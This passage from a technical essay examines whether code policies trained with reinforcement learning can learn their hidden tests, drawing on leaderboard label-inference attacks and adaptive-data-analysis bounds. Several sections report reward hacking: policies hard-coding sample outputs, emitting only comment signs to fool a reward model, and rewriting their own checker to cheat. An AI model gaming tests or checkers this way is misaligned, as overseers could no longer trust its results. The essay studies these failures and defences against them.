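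After 98 rounds he had recovered all 512 labels without training a classifier or downloading the images. This gave him a log-loss of 0.00000 and fourth place among 848 contestants. If the three classes were equally likely, the labels contained about 811 bits, so each score supplied more than eight bits on average. With pass/fail answers, which give at most one bit each, he would have needed at least 812 submissions.

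Whitehill also simulated a contest that scores only a fixed, secret subset of the test examples (512 of 2,048). With scores rounded to five decimal places, the attack recovered 93.6% of the labels. With one decimal place, it recovered 38.8%, not much more than the 33.3% expected from guessing.

*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) avoids the search through combinations when there are only two classes. The attacker assigns a different prime number p to each example and submits p/(1 + p) as the probability that the example's label is 1. For five examples with the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, the probabilities are 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12.

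If the true labels are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1, the probabilities assigned to them multiply to 165/6,912. The attacker can calculate this product from the log-loss. The denominator is the same for any labels, because it is the product of all the numbers 1 + p. The numerator is 165, or 3 × 5 × 11, so the second, third and fifth labels are 1. Every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so no other set of labels fits.

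With unlimited numerical precision, one score would be enough to recover any number of labels. On an ordinary computer, one query recovered every label for up to 10 examples and failed completely beyond 47. Aggarwal and colleagues got around this limit by using one query for every five labels, and recovered all 25,000 labels of a set of film reviews in about 53 milliseconds of computing time.

An attacker can still recover labels from noisy scores if the noise never exceeds some amount τ. To do this, the attacker chooses probabilities that keep the scores for any two sets of labels more than 2τ apart. Aggarwal and colleagues did this by making the contributions of successive labels grow like 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because every selection from these numbers has a different sum. This let them fully recover up to 12 labels from one score when the noise was at most 0.01, up to 8 at 0.1, and up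 to 6 at 1. With more queries, they again recovered all the labels.

*Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) extends the attack to many other scoring rules, including squared error. It also shows how to build the probes into a harmless-looking neural network, for contests that require a model instead of a list of predictions. As a defence, it recommends differential privacy, which adds noise calibrated so that the published scores reveal little about any single label.

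A count of passed tests is much less vulnerable, because each test adds either 0 or 1 and the prober can't change that. Twenty tests therefore give at most 21 different scores. Developers would lose this protection if they weighted five tests 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in the reward, because each total would show exactly which tests had passed.

### What these attacks need

All these methods combine many answers about the same hidden data. If an autograder chose new inputs for every submission, a binary search would have no fixed target. Whitehill's attack on a secret subset also depends on the subset staying the same. When the cancer-screening contest ended, the organisers ranked contestants on a larger test set, three quarters of which had never affected a published score, and Whitehill fell to 225th place. A training run that grades a problem on the same tests in every epoch gives a prober a fixed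 target.

The attackers also choose what they submit. A contestant loses nothing by submitting random guesses, because only the best score counts. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, each failed rollout in a group that also contains passes makes similar programs less likely. The policy's programs still vary between samples, and Acharya and Suresh's result suggests that this unplanned variation can be enough for reconstruction when the scores are counts. Under an all-or-nothing reward, variation is informative only if some of the programs have a realistic chance of passing.

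Finally, the attacker has to remember what the answers implied. Binary search requires a record of the current range and the inputs already found. The majority attack needs only a running total of votes for each label, rather than the full transcript of answers. The Ladder, the defence that Blum and Hardt propose, withholds most of the answers by publishing a new score only when it clearly beats the contestant's previous best. A policy in training can store what the answers implied only in its weights, and only experiments can show whether gradient updates preserve enough about the tests to have a similar effect.

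## Does a policy trained on these rewards learn the tests?

A gradient update uses much less of the information in a score than a prober does. When a probe fails in the squaring assignment, the student knows where to put the next threshold. A GRPO update after the same failure only makes the failed program less probable, without directing the policy towards the better threshold.

The policy samples programs according to their current probabilities, not according to what their scores might reveal about the tests. A language model may be able to explain binary search, but it can't carry one out across rollouts because its input doesn't include its earlier scores. A special case that helps pass a hidden test can become more common only after the policy has written it by chance and received a reward for it.

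### How long a lucky guess takes

Suppose a program passes only if it contains a particular guess, and the policy includes that guess in a fraction p of its rollouts. Let W be the average number of rollouts up to and including the first pass. The first rollout fails with probability 1 − p, and the wait then starts again, so W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p. If the guess appears in 1% of rollouts, the first pass takes 100 rollouts on average.

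A training run has a limited number of rollouts per problem, so the chance of succeeding at least once matters more than the average wait. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) gives this chance as 1 − (1 − p)^K for K rollouts that each succeed with probability p. With the 80 rollouts of the running example, the chance is 55% when p is 1%, 8% when p is 0.1%, and less than one in a million for guessing a random eight-digit number.

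An all-or-nothing reward is much harder to earn when it depends on several guesses instead of one. When m independent guesses must all be right, their probabilities multiply, and so do the average waits. If the policy gets each detail right 10% of the time, it needs an average of 1,000 rollouts to get three details right at once, and a million to get six. If each detail instead decided a separate test and the reward were the pass rate, every right guess would raise the score by itself, and the policy would produce each of the three details at least once in about 18 rollouts on average.

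Assuming that a policy gets each detail right independently often underestimates its chance of getting them all right. Someone who writes one test in the style of a particular library probably writes the others in that style too, so a policy that gets one detail right may get the rest right in the same program. A policy also doesn't need rewards to learn a test that appears in the problem statement. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025), which generates tests for reinforcement learning, removed problems whose only public test was already in the question.

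The policy also needs more than one success to learn the guess. If the guess started at a probability of 1% and every success doubled it, the first success would take about 100 rollouts, the next 50, then 25 and so on, for a total of nearly 200. If every success multiplied the probability by only 1.1, the total would be close to 1,100. Updates on other problems may undo some of the gain before the policy returns to this one.

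A result in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) gives the same scale by a different argument. For rollouts from a fixed policy, the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient in any direction is at most the square root of the pass rate. At a pass rate of 1%, the ratio is at most 0.1. Averaging over n rollouts multiplies it by √n, so it takes at least 100 rollouts for the signal to match the noise.

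*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement-learning failures, describes a run that never got past the waiting stage. A 14-billion-parameter model trained repeatedly on about 280 software-repair tasks. When the run stopped at step 146, only about 5% of rollouts passed any test, and the average reward was no higher than at step 16. Nearly every group consisted entirely of failures and so produced no update, and the policy did not learn the repairs or the tests from seeing the tasks repeatedly.

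### Guessing one number

In a blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, Bledden measured the waiting time in nearly the simplest possible case. A small neural network received the same input every time and had to output one secret number between 1 and N. Bledden trained it either by direct supervision, on the number itself, or by reinforcement learning, where the only feedback was whether its guess was exactly right. Each condition was run with ten random seeds.

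| Possible values (N) | Episodes with direct supervision | Episodes with a right/wrong reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 19 |
| 100 | 2 | 129 |
| 500 | 2 | 599 |

Bledden fitted a curve in which the number of episodes grows as N^0.89, and took the exponent to mean that the network did slightly better than random search. The counts don't support that reading, because all three are above N, the average number of episodes needed when guessing at random and forgetting earlier guesses. The exponent is below 1 because the counts exceeded N by the largest proportion at N = 10.

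Planning would not have helped much in this task. A wrong guess rules out only one number, so even remembering every past guess would only halve the average wait. In the squaring assignment, by contrast, a planner could find one of 500 numbers in nine submissions. The experiment therefore confirms the 1/p rule but can't show how much a policy loses by being unable to plan.

Bledden also tried a reward for being close to the number. Training took 7,004 episodes with 10 possible values and reached the 10,000-episode limit with 100 or 500, so a more detailed reward doesn't automatically speed up learning.

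The language-model version used a 1-billion-parameter model, 100 possible values and at most 500 episodes, and only 3 of 120 runs converged. None of the supervised runs converged, even though they were given the answer, so the problem was the set-up, as Bledden says. This small personal study of one toy task is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it provides no evidence about how a large model treats a test suite.

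### Code models after repeated rewards

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, trained models for competitive programming with a pass-rate reward and then inspected 700 programs by hand, four for each of 175 LiveCodeBench problems. They found a hacking pattern in 60 of the programs: 56 hard-coded sample inputs and outputs, and four returned a constant or another degenerate guess. All but one of the 60 failed the hidden tests, and the one that passed also contained a correct general algorithm.

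The values hard-coded in the 56 programs came from the visible sample cases, so they are not evidence that the policy memorised hidden tests. The 175 problems were also evaluation problems, so no reward had ever depended on their hidden tests and there was no leakage for the audit to find. The audit does show that a trained policy sometimes special-cases the examples it can see, and that this rarely works when the other tests are good.

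One experiment comes closer to answering the question because the policy was trained repeatedly on the same few problems. In *DRIVE*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2025) picked four LiveCodeBench problems at random and trained a model on only those for 60 steps, with eight rollouts per problem. Accuracy rose from 15.6% and 22% to about 80% on two problems, rose from 12% to 36.7% on a third, and stayed at 12.5% on the fourth.

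If every step covered all four problems, each problem received 480 rollouts, about twice as many as in the heavily repeated runs described earlier. If accuracy means the share of rollouts that passed, the problem that did not improve still produced plenty of updates, because at a pass rate of 12.5%, about two-thirds of groups of eight rollouts contain both a pass and a failure. A policy that could easily memorise tests should have improved on this problem as well.

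The two successes could in principle be memorisation, since the experiment had no fresh tests for the same problems. But the problem that reached 36.7% improved more slowly when Zhu and colleagues trained on it alone, which suggests ordinary learning. Training on the three other problems could have helped by giving the policy practice at programming, whereas knowing their tests would not have helped. Zhu and colleagues also found that more rollouts per step sped up learning on a single hard problem, as expected from the waiting time. These runs covered only one to four problems, so they don't settle what the policy learned.

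The most careful measurement of memorisation is older and concerns a different reward. In *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2025) mainly studied a 1.8-billion-parameter Gemini model, which is tiny by present standards. Its reward came from a second model trained to predict which code completions people prefer. They trained this reward model on a set of code examples, then gave the policy only the beginnings of those examples and trained it on the reward model's scores. As with hidden tests, information about the rest of each example could reach the policy only through a score.

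An example counted as memorised if the policy reproduced the withheld code almost exactly and a control model that had never trained on the examples did not. The policy memorised 0.9% of the examples when trained through the reward and 17.6% when fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the full text. For invented file paths that contained people's names, the figures were 0% and 50%. The policy did see the prompts during training through the reward, but it had memorised fewer than 0.5% of them after 70 epochs.

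The low figures are consistent with how few bits of information a score can carry. But reproducing dozens of tokens exactly takes far more information than knowing that a test expects an empty list, so a policy could be near zero on this measure and still have learned many small facts about a test suite.

### Looking for traces of training problems

Membership inference means trying to determine whether a particular item was in a model's training data. Most methods check whether the model assigns the item an unusually high probability, but this can fail completely after reinforcement learning.

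Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, mixed 64 problems from a mathematics benchmark into a training set of 640 and kept 64 similar problems out. They then tried to tell the two sets apart using the probability that the trained model assigned to the written solutions. A score of 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect separation. The score was 0.908 after two epochs of supervised training on the solutions. It was 0.494 after reinforcement learning with a reward that checked only the final answer, although 59 of the 64 problems had contributed to at least one update.

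After training, the model's accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the included problems and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the others. The resulting gap of 8.2 points has a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 15.9, so its size is very uncertain. We also can't tell from it whether the policy remembered answers or got better at the method, because the hidden part of each problem is a single final answer and either kind of learning can improve accuracy.

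Comparing behaviour before and after training works better than looking at probabilities alone. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, sampled answers from a model before and after training and measured how much the success rate and wording had changed. On the same scale from chance to perfect separation, their method scored 0.71 to 0.84. It worked best, at 0.77 to 0.94, on problems where training had changed the success rate or left it strictly between 0 and 100%. On problems that neither model ever solved, it scored 0.53 to 0.69. This is consistent with a problem leaving a strong trace only once some rollouts succeed.

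*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) builds a benchmark for this kind of detection by adding half the problems from two mathematics competitions to a training set. The task in this benchmark is also to recognise problems.

None of these studies isolates the leakage of hidden tests. To do so, researchers would have to train a policy for many epochs and measure its test-specific gap, and no one appears to have published such an experiment. The evidence for and against a policy learning the contents of its tests is therefore indirect.

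### Why gaps in a suite should come before its contents

A policy has to guess what a test contains, but it can be rewarded for errors the suite doesn't test for without guessing. In the sorting example, program B, which drops repeats, makes up 10% of the untrained policy's rollouts. A group of eight rollouts therefore has a 57% chance of including B at least once, so the first update can reinforce it.

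Test suites written by the same generator also tend to share gaps. If the suites don't test repeated values, code that handles repeats carelessly earns rewards on many problems, and each reward strengthens the policy's tendency to write such code. By contrast, knowing that one suite contains [10, 9, 2] helps with only one problem, which the policy may not see again for an entire epoch.

The order depends on probabilities, so it has exceptions. For example, a policy can get an unstated choice between an empty list and nothing right by chance as easily as it can come across any gap. The claim holds for contents that are hard to guess, such as particular numbers, exact error messages and the names of private functions.

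*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* allows a comparison within one collection of tasks. Before any training, between 19% and 36% of the distinct repairs that passed the tests were wrong at each level of difficulty. Of the 432 tasks with a passing repair, 224 had at least one that was wrong. Training could therefore reward wrong repairs from the first step.

Hard-to-guess test contents had the opposite effect. Of the tasks that the untrained model never solved, 74% had a test that rejected correct repairs, often because it required an exact string or an interface that the problem report didn't specify. These tasks stayed unsolved during training and almost never produced an update. When the researchers added a sentence stating the missing requirement to the descriptions of such tasks, the untrained model's passes rose by 2.1 out of 8 on average, and one task went from none to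 seven. The rewards had not supplied this information during training. But training lasted only 2.5 epochs, or about 20 rollouts per task, so the result supports the predicted order but doesn't show what happens after hundreds of rollouts.

### When a gap turns into a habit

By this argument, gaps in the tests earn rewards early, but the policy won't necessarily exploit them more and more. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 400 steps on 250 short Python problems with about three tests each. It used a larger suite, with about 105 tests per problem, to identify programs that had earned a reward only because the small suite missed an error.

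The frequency of such programs stayed flat during training in two model families and fell in the third, and doubling the length of training did not increase it. The untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded cases in the main model found real bugs in about 48%; the rest were not verified as errors. In the largest category, the 55 wrong programs were all different and showed no sign of deliberate exploitation.

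The frequency can stay flat because the update treats all passing programs alike, as in the sorting example.

Training favours a shortcut that passes more reliably than an honest attempt. Suppose the policy tries each half the time, and honest attempts pass 60% of the time while shortcuts pass 95%. The average reward is 0.775, so shortcuts score above average and honest attempts below it. Each update then tends to shift the policy towards the shortcut.

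*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes a task where this probably happened. The policy sees trains labelled as going east or west and has to state a rule, such as that trains carrying red cars go east. The checker accepted any output that gave the right label for every listed train, so the policy could always pass by listing the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, which is difficult. In controlled training, this checker led to the shortcut, and a stricter checker that also required the answer to hold in logically equivalent versions of the task eliminated it.

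Pappu and colleagues found a cruder case. When they weakened the penalty that kept the policy close to its starting point, it ended up writing nothing but "#", the sign that opens a comment in Python. Comments made up 40–50% of the lines in the code examples used to train the reward model, and the researchers suspect that it learned to score any comment highly. The policy therefore exploited a flaw in the reward model in a study where it memorised hardly any of that model's training data.

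Simple errors in a checker are easy to find even without a language model. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) built small checkers with realistic bugs, such as accepting the first number in a response or treating printed text as proof of a correct program. Basic search and optimisation methods reliably found outputs that exploited these bugs.

A policy may still take a long time to start using a shortcut. In the arithmetic task where the policy could rewrite its own checker, only two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues tested learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. Most of the larger models among the other six began to cheat once their earlier training included a few examples of cheating. In a further experiment, the researchers gave versions of three small models 2,000 training examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. The versions that had seen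 10% or 20% started cheating sooner than those that had seen 5%. For one of the three models, all the versions ended up cheating at about the same high rate, so a larger share of cheating examples only made the cheating start sooner. Similarly, a policy should learn to exploit a gap in a test suite sooner if it is more likely to exploit that gap when reinforcement learning begins.

It is less clear whether gaps in a test suite harm the final model. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, training on the larger suite improved performance on new problems by only 0.20 points, indistinguishable from zero. *CodeContests+* (2025) reports consistent gains on LiveCodeBench from training a 32-billion-parameter model with better tests. The two studies differ in model size and in the kind of problem. Better tests can also help by accepting correct programs that the old tests rejected, so the gains can't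 all be attributed to closing gaps.

Test contents that are easy to guess may be a greater risk than their small number of bits suggests. When two correct repairs differ only in an unstated convention, only the one that matches the test is rewarded, and the update favours it. In the software-repair study, about a fifth of the groups that produced updates came from tasks that the untrained model sometimes solved and whose tests rejected some correct repairs. Rewards can teach a policy the contents of a test under these conditions, because the right guess occurs often enough to be rewarded and the wrong guess fails. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* did not measure whether the policy came to reproduce the particular details those tests required.

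## What does the theory of reused holdout data guarantee?

There is little direct evidence on whether policies fit their hidden tests, but statisticians have studied a closely related problem, in which an analyst consults the same holdout set many times and lets each answer influence the next question. They have proved limits on how much the analyst can overfit the holdout set. These limits hold whatever strategy the analyst follows, so they should also hold for a policy in training, where the policy is the analyst, each program is a question, the hidden test suite is the holdout set, and the reward is the answer.

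### A program written before the tests

Suppose a programmer finishes a program, and an examiner then draws n tests at random from a huge pool. The program's pass rate on those tests differs from its pass rate on the whole pool only by chance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the two rates differ by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²).

Setting this probability to 5% and solving for t gives the margin at 95% confidence, √(ln 40 / 2n). The margin is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 tests and 30 points for 20 tests. A suite of 20 tests therefore measures a program's pass rate only roughly, even if the programmer has never received a reward from it.

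The inequality extends to several programs with a modestly wider margin, as long as all of them exist before the examiner draws the tests. By the union bound, the chance that at least one program has a large gap is at most the sum of the chances for each program. For 1,000 tests, a margin of 6.2 points covers 50 programs at once.

This argument fails when the choice of programs is adaptive, meaning that the programmer learns whether each program passed and uses the result to write the next one. There are then two possible second programs, four possible third programs and 1,024 possible eleventh programs, and which one the programmer writes depends on the tests. A margin that covers only the eleven programs the examiner ran is too small.

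According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), the holdout set has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of questions if the analyst fixes them all in advance, but in proportion to that number if the analyst chooses them adaptively, based on earlier answers, and receives exact averages. An analyst can use exact averages to reconstruct nearly the whole dataset, then ask one question for which that dataset does not represent the population.

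### Counting the possible transcripts

A short argument restores the guarantee by covering every program that training could have produced. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove it in a general form, and Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, apply it to AI research agents. For k pass/fail rewards it goes as follows:

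1. Hold the starting weights and the random numbers fixed, as before, so that the final program depends only on the transcript of k rewards.
2. List the final program for every possible transcript. The list has at most 2^k entries, and in principle someone could write it down before drawing the tests.
3. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to each entry. Each has a gap larger than t with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²).
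4. Add these probabilities. The chance that any entry has a gap larger than t is at most 2^k × 2e^(−2nt²).
5. Set this total equal to δ, the accepted risk of error, and solve for t.

With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

gap ≤ √((k ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n).

The program that training produces is on the list, so the limit applies to it however the policy used its rewards. The limit also applies to a final policy that can write a different program each time, because its average pass rate on any one test is still between 0 and 1.

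In the general form, if a misleading outcome has probability at most β when the program is fixed in advance, its probability is at most 2^k × β after k bits of feedback, so each additional bit doubles this bound. The result holds even if the tests aren't independent and the score isn't an average.

The total includes only transcripts that can occur. Dwork and colleagues use this in SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions but stops after a set number of "yes" answers. If a hidden suite allowed up to 80 attempts but stopped returning results after two passes, only 3,241 transcripts would be possible, equivalent to about 12 bits instead of 80. The Ladder, the leaderboard defence mentioned earlier, relies on the same kind of count.

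### Counting information instead

The counting theorem counts every reward as a full bit, even if the reward is almost certain. Mutual information is a finer measure. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, consider an analyst who looks at many results and reports one of them. If the noise in each result has scale σ, the reported result is too high by at most σ√(2I) on average, where I is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice and the results. One bit is 0.69 nats.

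Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended the result to algorithms with infinitely many possible outputs, such as the weights of a neural network. For n independent tests that a program either passes or fails, their limit becomes

average gap ≤ √(I / 2n).

At a pass rate of 1%, the 80 rewards of the running example carry at most 6.5 bits, or 4.5 nats. The average gap on 20 tests is then at most 33 points, whereas the counting theorem gives no useful limit for 80 rewards.

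Russo and Zou show that this limit becomes nearly exact when an analyst picks the largest of many independent, normally distributed results. As a small example with code, suppose 16 programs each pass half of the pool, and their results on 20 tests are independent. The best of the 16 passes about 14 of the 20 tests, so its score overstates its pass rate on the whole pool by about 20 percentage points. The choice of one program out of 16 carries at most 4 bits of information, for which the limit is 26 points.

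However, the limit applies only to the average. A faulty grader might publish the whole suite in one training run out of 100 and reveal nothing in the others. For the suite of 20 random integers, which takes 338 bits to specify, the grader would reveal only about 3.4 bits on average, but the policy could memorise the whole suite in the run where it was published. Dwork and colleagues warn that low mutual information doesn't make bad outcomes very rare. Xu and Raginsky also give a version of the limit for a stated confidence level, but it divides the information by the accepted risk, so at 95% confidence each bit counts as 20 bits.

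Russo and Zou call the quantity I "bad information usage" because it measures how much the analyst's choice depends on noise, which is whatever would change if someone collected the data again. For code, the noise is the particular selection of tests, so this quantity excludes what the rewards teach the policy about the task.

### What the limits amount to for code rewards

The table applies the counting theorem at 95% confidence to a problem with 20 hidden tests and to a validation set of 1,000 problems.

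| Bits of feedback | Largest gap, 20 hidden tests | Largest gap, 1,000 validation problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 points | 4.3 points |
| 9 | 50 points | 7.0 points |
| 50 | 98 points | 14 points |
| 80 | no limit | 17 points |

With 20 tests, nine bits are enough to raise the limit on the gap to 50 points, and the running example supplies eight rewards in its first epoch. The limit passes 100 points in the seventh epoch and excludes nothing after that. Lowering the limit to 10 points for 80 rewards would require about 3,000 hidden tests. By contrast, 185 tests that had never influenced a reward would give the same limit for the finished program, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to them directly.

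Training on more problems doesn't help, because each one adds rewards as well as tests. A thousand such problems have 20,000 tests and produce 80,000 rewards, which is still four bits per test. Even without the allowance for confidence, a margin of 10 points permits only one bit per 35 tests.

The theory gives a useful guarantee when a team consults a large validation set sparingly. Suppose a team asks 50 times whether its latest model beats the best one so far on 1,000 problems. The final model's score is then within 14 points of its true success rate at 95% confidence, so two models' scores have to differ by more than 28 points before the team can reliably tell which is better. If the team instead saves 50 models without consulting the validation set and uses it only at the end to pick the best, the choice has only 50 possible outcomes and the margin is 6.2 points.

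Detailed feedback uses up this protection quickly. In *VERSE*, the system that improves a coding agent receives a summary after each round naming the validation tasks that its latest change fixed or broke. With 50 validation tasks, that can amount to 50 bits per round, and after three rounds the counting theorem no longer gives a limit. The real amount is probably much smaller, since most tasks are unlikely to change status in a given round. The summary omits the tasks' content to limit overfitting.

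For a suite of 20 tests attached to one training problem, the theory explains what affects the risk but doesn't guarantee that the risk is small. Its limit on the gap grows with the square root of the number of bits per test, so coarser rewards, fewer repetitions and larger suites should all help. The limit has to cover a policy that uses every reward as efficiently as possible, so a limit above 100 points is not evidence of a large gap. Some attacks do come fairly close to the limit. With 1,000 one-bit answers about 1,000 labels, the majority-vote attack that Zheng simulated gained about 30 points, and the limit is 59.

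### Answering only when it matters

One way to stretch a holdout set is to reveal less of it. Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout for an analyst who can freely examine a separate training set. Whoever runs it chooses a threshold, an amount of noise and a budget. It then handles each question in these steps:

1. Calculate the average that the analyst asked for, once on the training set and once on the holdout set.
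2. Add random noise to the threshold and compare the result with the difference between the two averages.
3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, give the training average as the answer.
4. If it is above, give the holdout average plus fresh noise, and subtract one from the budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

With a threshold of 4 points, an analyst whose classifier gets 71% on the training set and 69% on the holdout set will usually receive the answer 71%, and learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If the classifier gets 80% and 62%, the analyst will receive an answer near 62% and use up one unit of budget. Only such disagreements use up the budget, so an analyst who seldom overfits can ask a very large number of questions.

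The guarantee comes from differential privacy, the defence that Aggarwal and colleagues recommended for contest scores. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing any one item in the data changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. Replacing one of n holdout items shifts an average by at most 1/n. Thresholdout uses Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, so with noise of scale σ this shift changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^(1/(σn)). Dwork and colleagues show that ε is at most 2B/(σn) over a whole session with budget B, however many questions Thresholdout answered from the training set.

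An overfitted classifier does better on holdout items than on fresh ones, and privacy limits this difference. It ensures that replacing one holdout item with a fresh one only slightly changes the distribution of classifiers the analyst ends up with. The final classifier's expected accuracy on a holdout item is therefore at most e^ε times its expected accuracy on a new item. The average gap is at most e^ε − 1, or about 5 percentage points for ε = 0.05. The analyst cannot weaken this protection by doing further computation on the answers. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* describes the result for averages as folklore among experts and proves that large gaps are also rare.

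Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded a minimum size, then built a classifier that took a vote among the 500 strongest. With an ordinary holdout set, the classifier's measured accuracy was over 63%.

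That figure comes from adding up small chance correlations, as in the leaderboard attack. Each attribute that survives the selection has a correlation of about 0.015 with the holdout labels. Summed over 500 attributes, these correlations give the correct label a lead of about a third of a standard deviation, so the classifier is right 63% of the time. When the analyst could access the holdout set only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy. In a second version, 20 attributes carried a weak real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

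The experiment used much less noise than the proof requires. Under the proof's formula, answering 80 questions to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, with a budget of one disagreement, takes about 1.3 million holdout items. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2020) found that general worst-case guarantees are often no better than using fresh data for every question. In the paper's simulations, Thresholdout kept its errors within 10 percentage points for all 40,000 questions whenever it had more than 5,000 data points. The best proven limits for Thresholdout alone gave no useful guarantee at those sizes.

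Random subsampling can protect holdout data without designed noise. Blanc (2023) proves in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* that this works if each question is answered from a small random part of the data and has only a few possible answers. If every pass/fail reward uses w tests drawn afresh from a bank of n, T rewards reveal at most 4Tw/n nats about the bank. For 80 rewards, each from 20 tests out of 1,000, that is about 9 bits, and the average gap is at most 6 points. Running all 1,000 tests every time would raise the limit on the average gap to 17 points. The formula gives no benefit when the bank has only 20 tests.

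### Why nobody can answer unlimited questions

Adding simple noise to each answer lets the number of accurate answers grow roughly with n², where n is the number of holdout examples, while exact averages let it grow only with n. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014) shows that no efficient algorithm can accurately answer slightly more than n³ adaptive questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowers this limit to the order of n², close to what simple noise achieves. Both results rely on a standard assumption from cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions).

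The proof constructs a hostile analyst who knows the distribution the data came from but not which items are in the sample. The analyst encrypts the questions so that whoever answers them can read only the parts about items in the sample. The answers therefore gradually reveal which items those are. To identify them, Steinke and Ullman adapted a method for tracing pirated television, in which a company gives every subscriber a slightly different stream and uses the illegal copies to find out who is leaking them. Once the analyst has reconstructed the sample, they can easily ask a question on which it is misleading.

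If each data point has on the order of n² attributes, the barrier applies even to algorithms with unlimited computing power. With fewer attributes, slow algorithms can answer far more than n² questions. For 20 tests, n² is 400, but the theorem doesn't show that 400 rewards are safe, because it describes only how the limit grows and leaves out constants. A policy is also very different from the hostile analyst, because it doesn't choose its programs to identify tests. The result rules out a perfect general defence, but some defences may still work against ordinary training.

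### Where hidden tests differ from a random sample

Every margin so far assumes the tests are drawn independently at random from a pool. But a person who writes 20 tests for a sorting function picks them deliberately, choosing the empty list, a list with one element, a list already in order and so on. No pool would yield another 20 of the same kind, so the theory has no exact "fresh test" to compare them with.

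A test generator does define a pool, but the guarantee covers only other tests from the same generator. For instance, program B in the sorting example has a gap of zero if the generator never produces repeats. The theorems limit how well a policy can learn which tests are in the suite, but they don't protect against errors that the generator can never expose.

Tests in one suite are also often near-copies. If 20 tests form four clusters and a program always passes or fails a whole cluster, there are only four independent results. The margin for a program written in advance then rises from 30 to 68 points. Russo and Zou's limit doesn't require independence, but dependence increases the noise scale σ, which loosens the limit in much the same way.

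The privacy argument works for averages because one test can change an average only slightly. But an all-or-nothing reward can flip from 1 to 0 when a single test changes, so hiding the change would take noise about as large as the reward itself. Only the counting and information limits apply readily to such rewards.

A more fundamental difference is that the analyst in the theory learns from the training set and uses the holdout set only to check the result, so a vague answer does little harm. In reinforcement learning, the policy is also meant to learn from the hidden tests, so withholding answers as a defence removes some of the training signal.

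### A reward that starts from the visible tests

A training team could still try to build a reward modeled on Thresholdout. By default, the reward would be a program's pass rate on the visible tests. If its pass rate on the hidden tests differed from that by more than a noisy threshold, the reward would instead be the hidden pass rate plus noise, and this would use up one unit of the problem's budget. A program that hard-codes the visible outputs would usually exceed the threshold. The reward for a program that does equally well on both suites would reveal very little about the hidden tests.

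Small suites make this difficult because their pass rates can differ by chance. If a program passes each test independently with probability one half, and there are 5 visible and 20 hidden tests, its two pass rates differ by more than 4 points about 92% of the time. Programs that aren't overfitted to the visible tests would therefore soon exhaust the budget. Chance differences would rarely exceed a threshold of 50 points, but a program that passed every visible test and only half the hidden ones could then keep its full reward.

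The default answer also removes some of the most useful feedback. Suppose all eight programs in a group pass the visible tests, but only four pass all 20 hidden tests and the other four fail one edge case. An ordinary pass-rate reward gives the first four an advantage of +1 and the other four −1. With a threshold of 10 points, all eight would normally receive the same reward, so the group would produce no update.

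Noise causes a further problem in GRPO. If eight programs have the same hidden pass rate and each receives separate noise, their rewards differ slightly. Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns even tiny differences into advantages of ordinary size, so the policy learns from noise. Using the same noise for the whole group avoids this but gives no protection, because the noise cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

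Experiments with faulty graders give an idea of how much noisy rewards harm learning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grader errors and concludes that random ones mostly slow learning, though they can also lower the final accuracy. In one of these studies, flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of rewards a whole group at a time lowered it by less than 2. Tolerance also depends on the model. In another study, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards on 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 76% without noise, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

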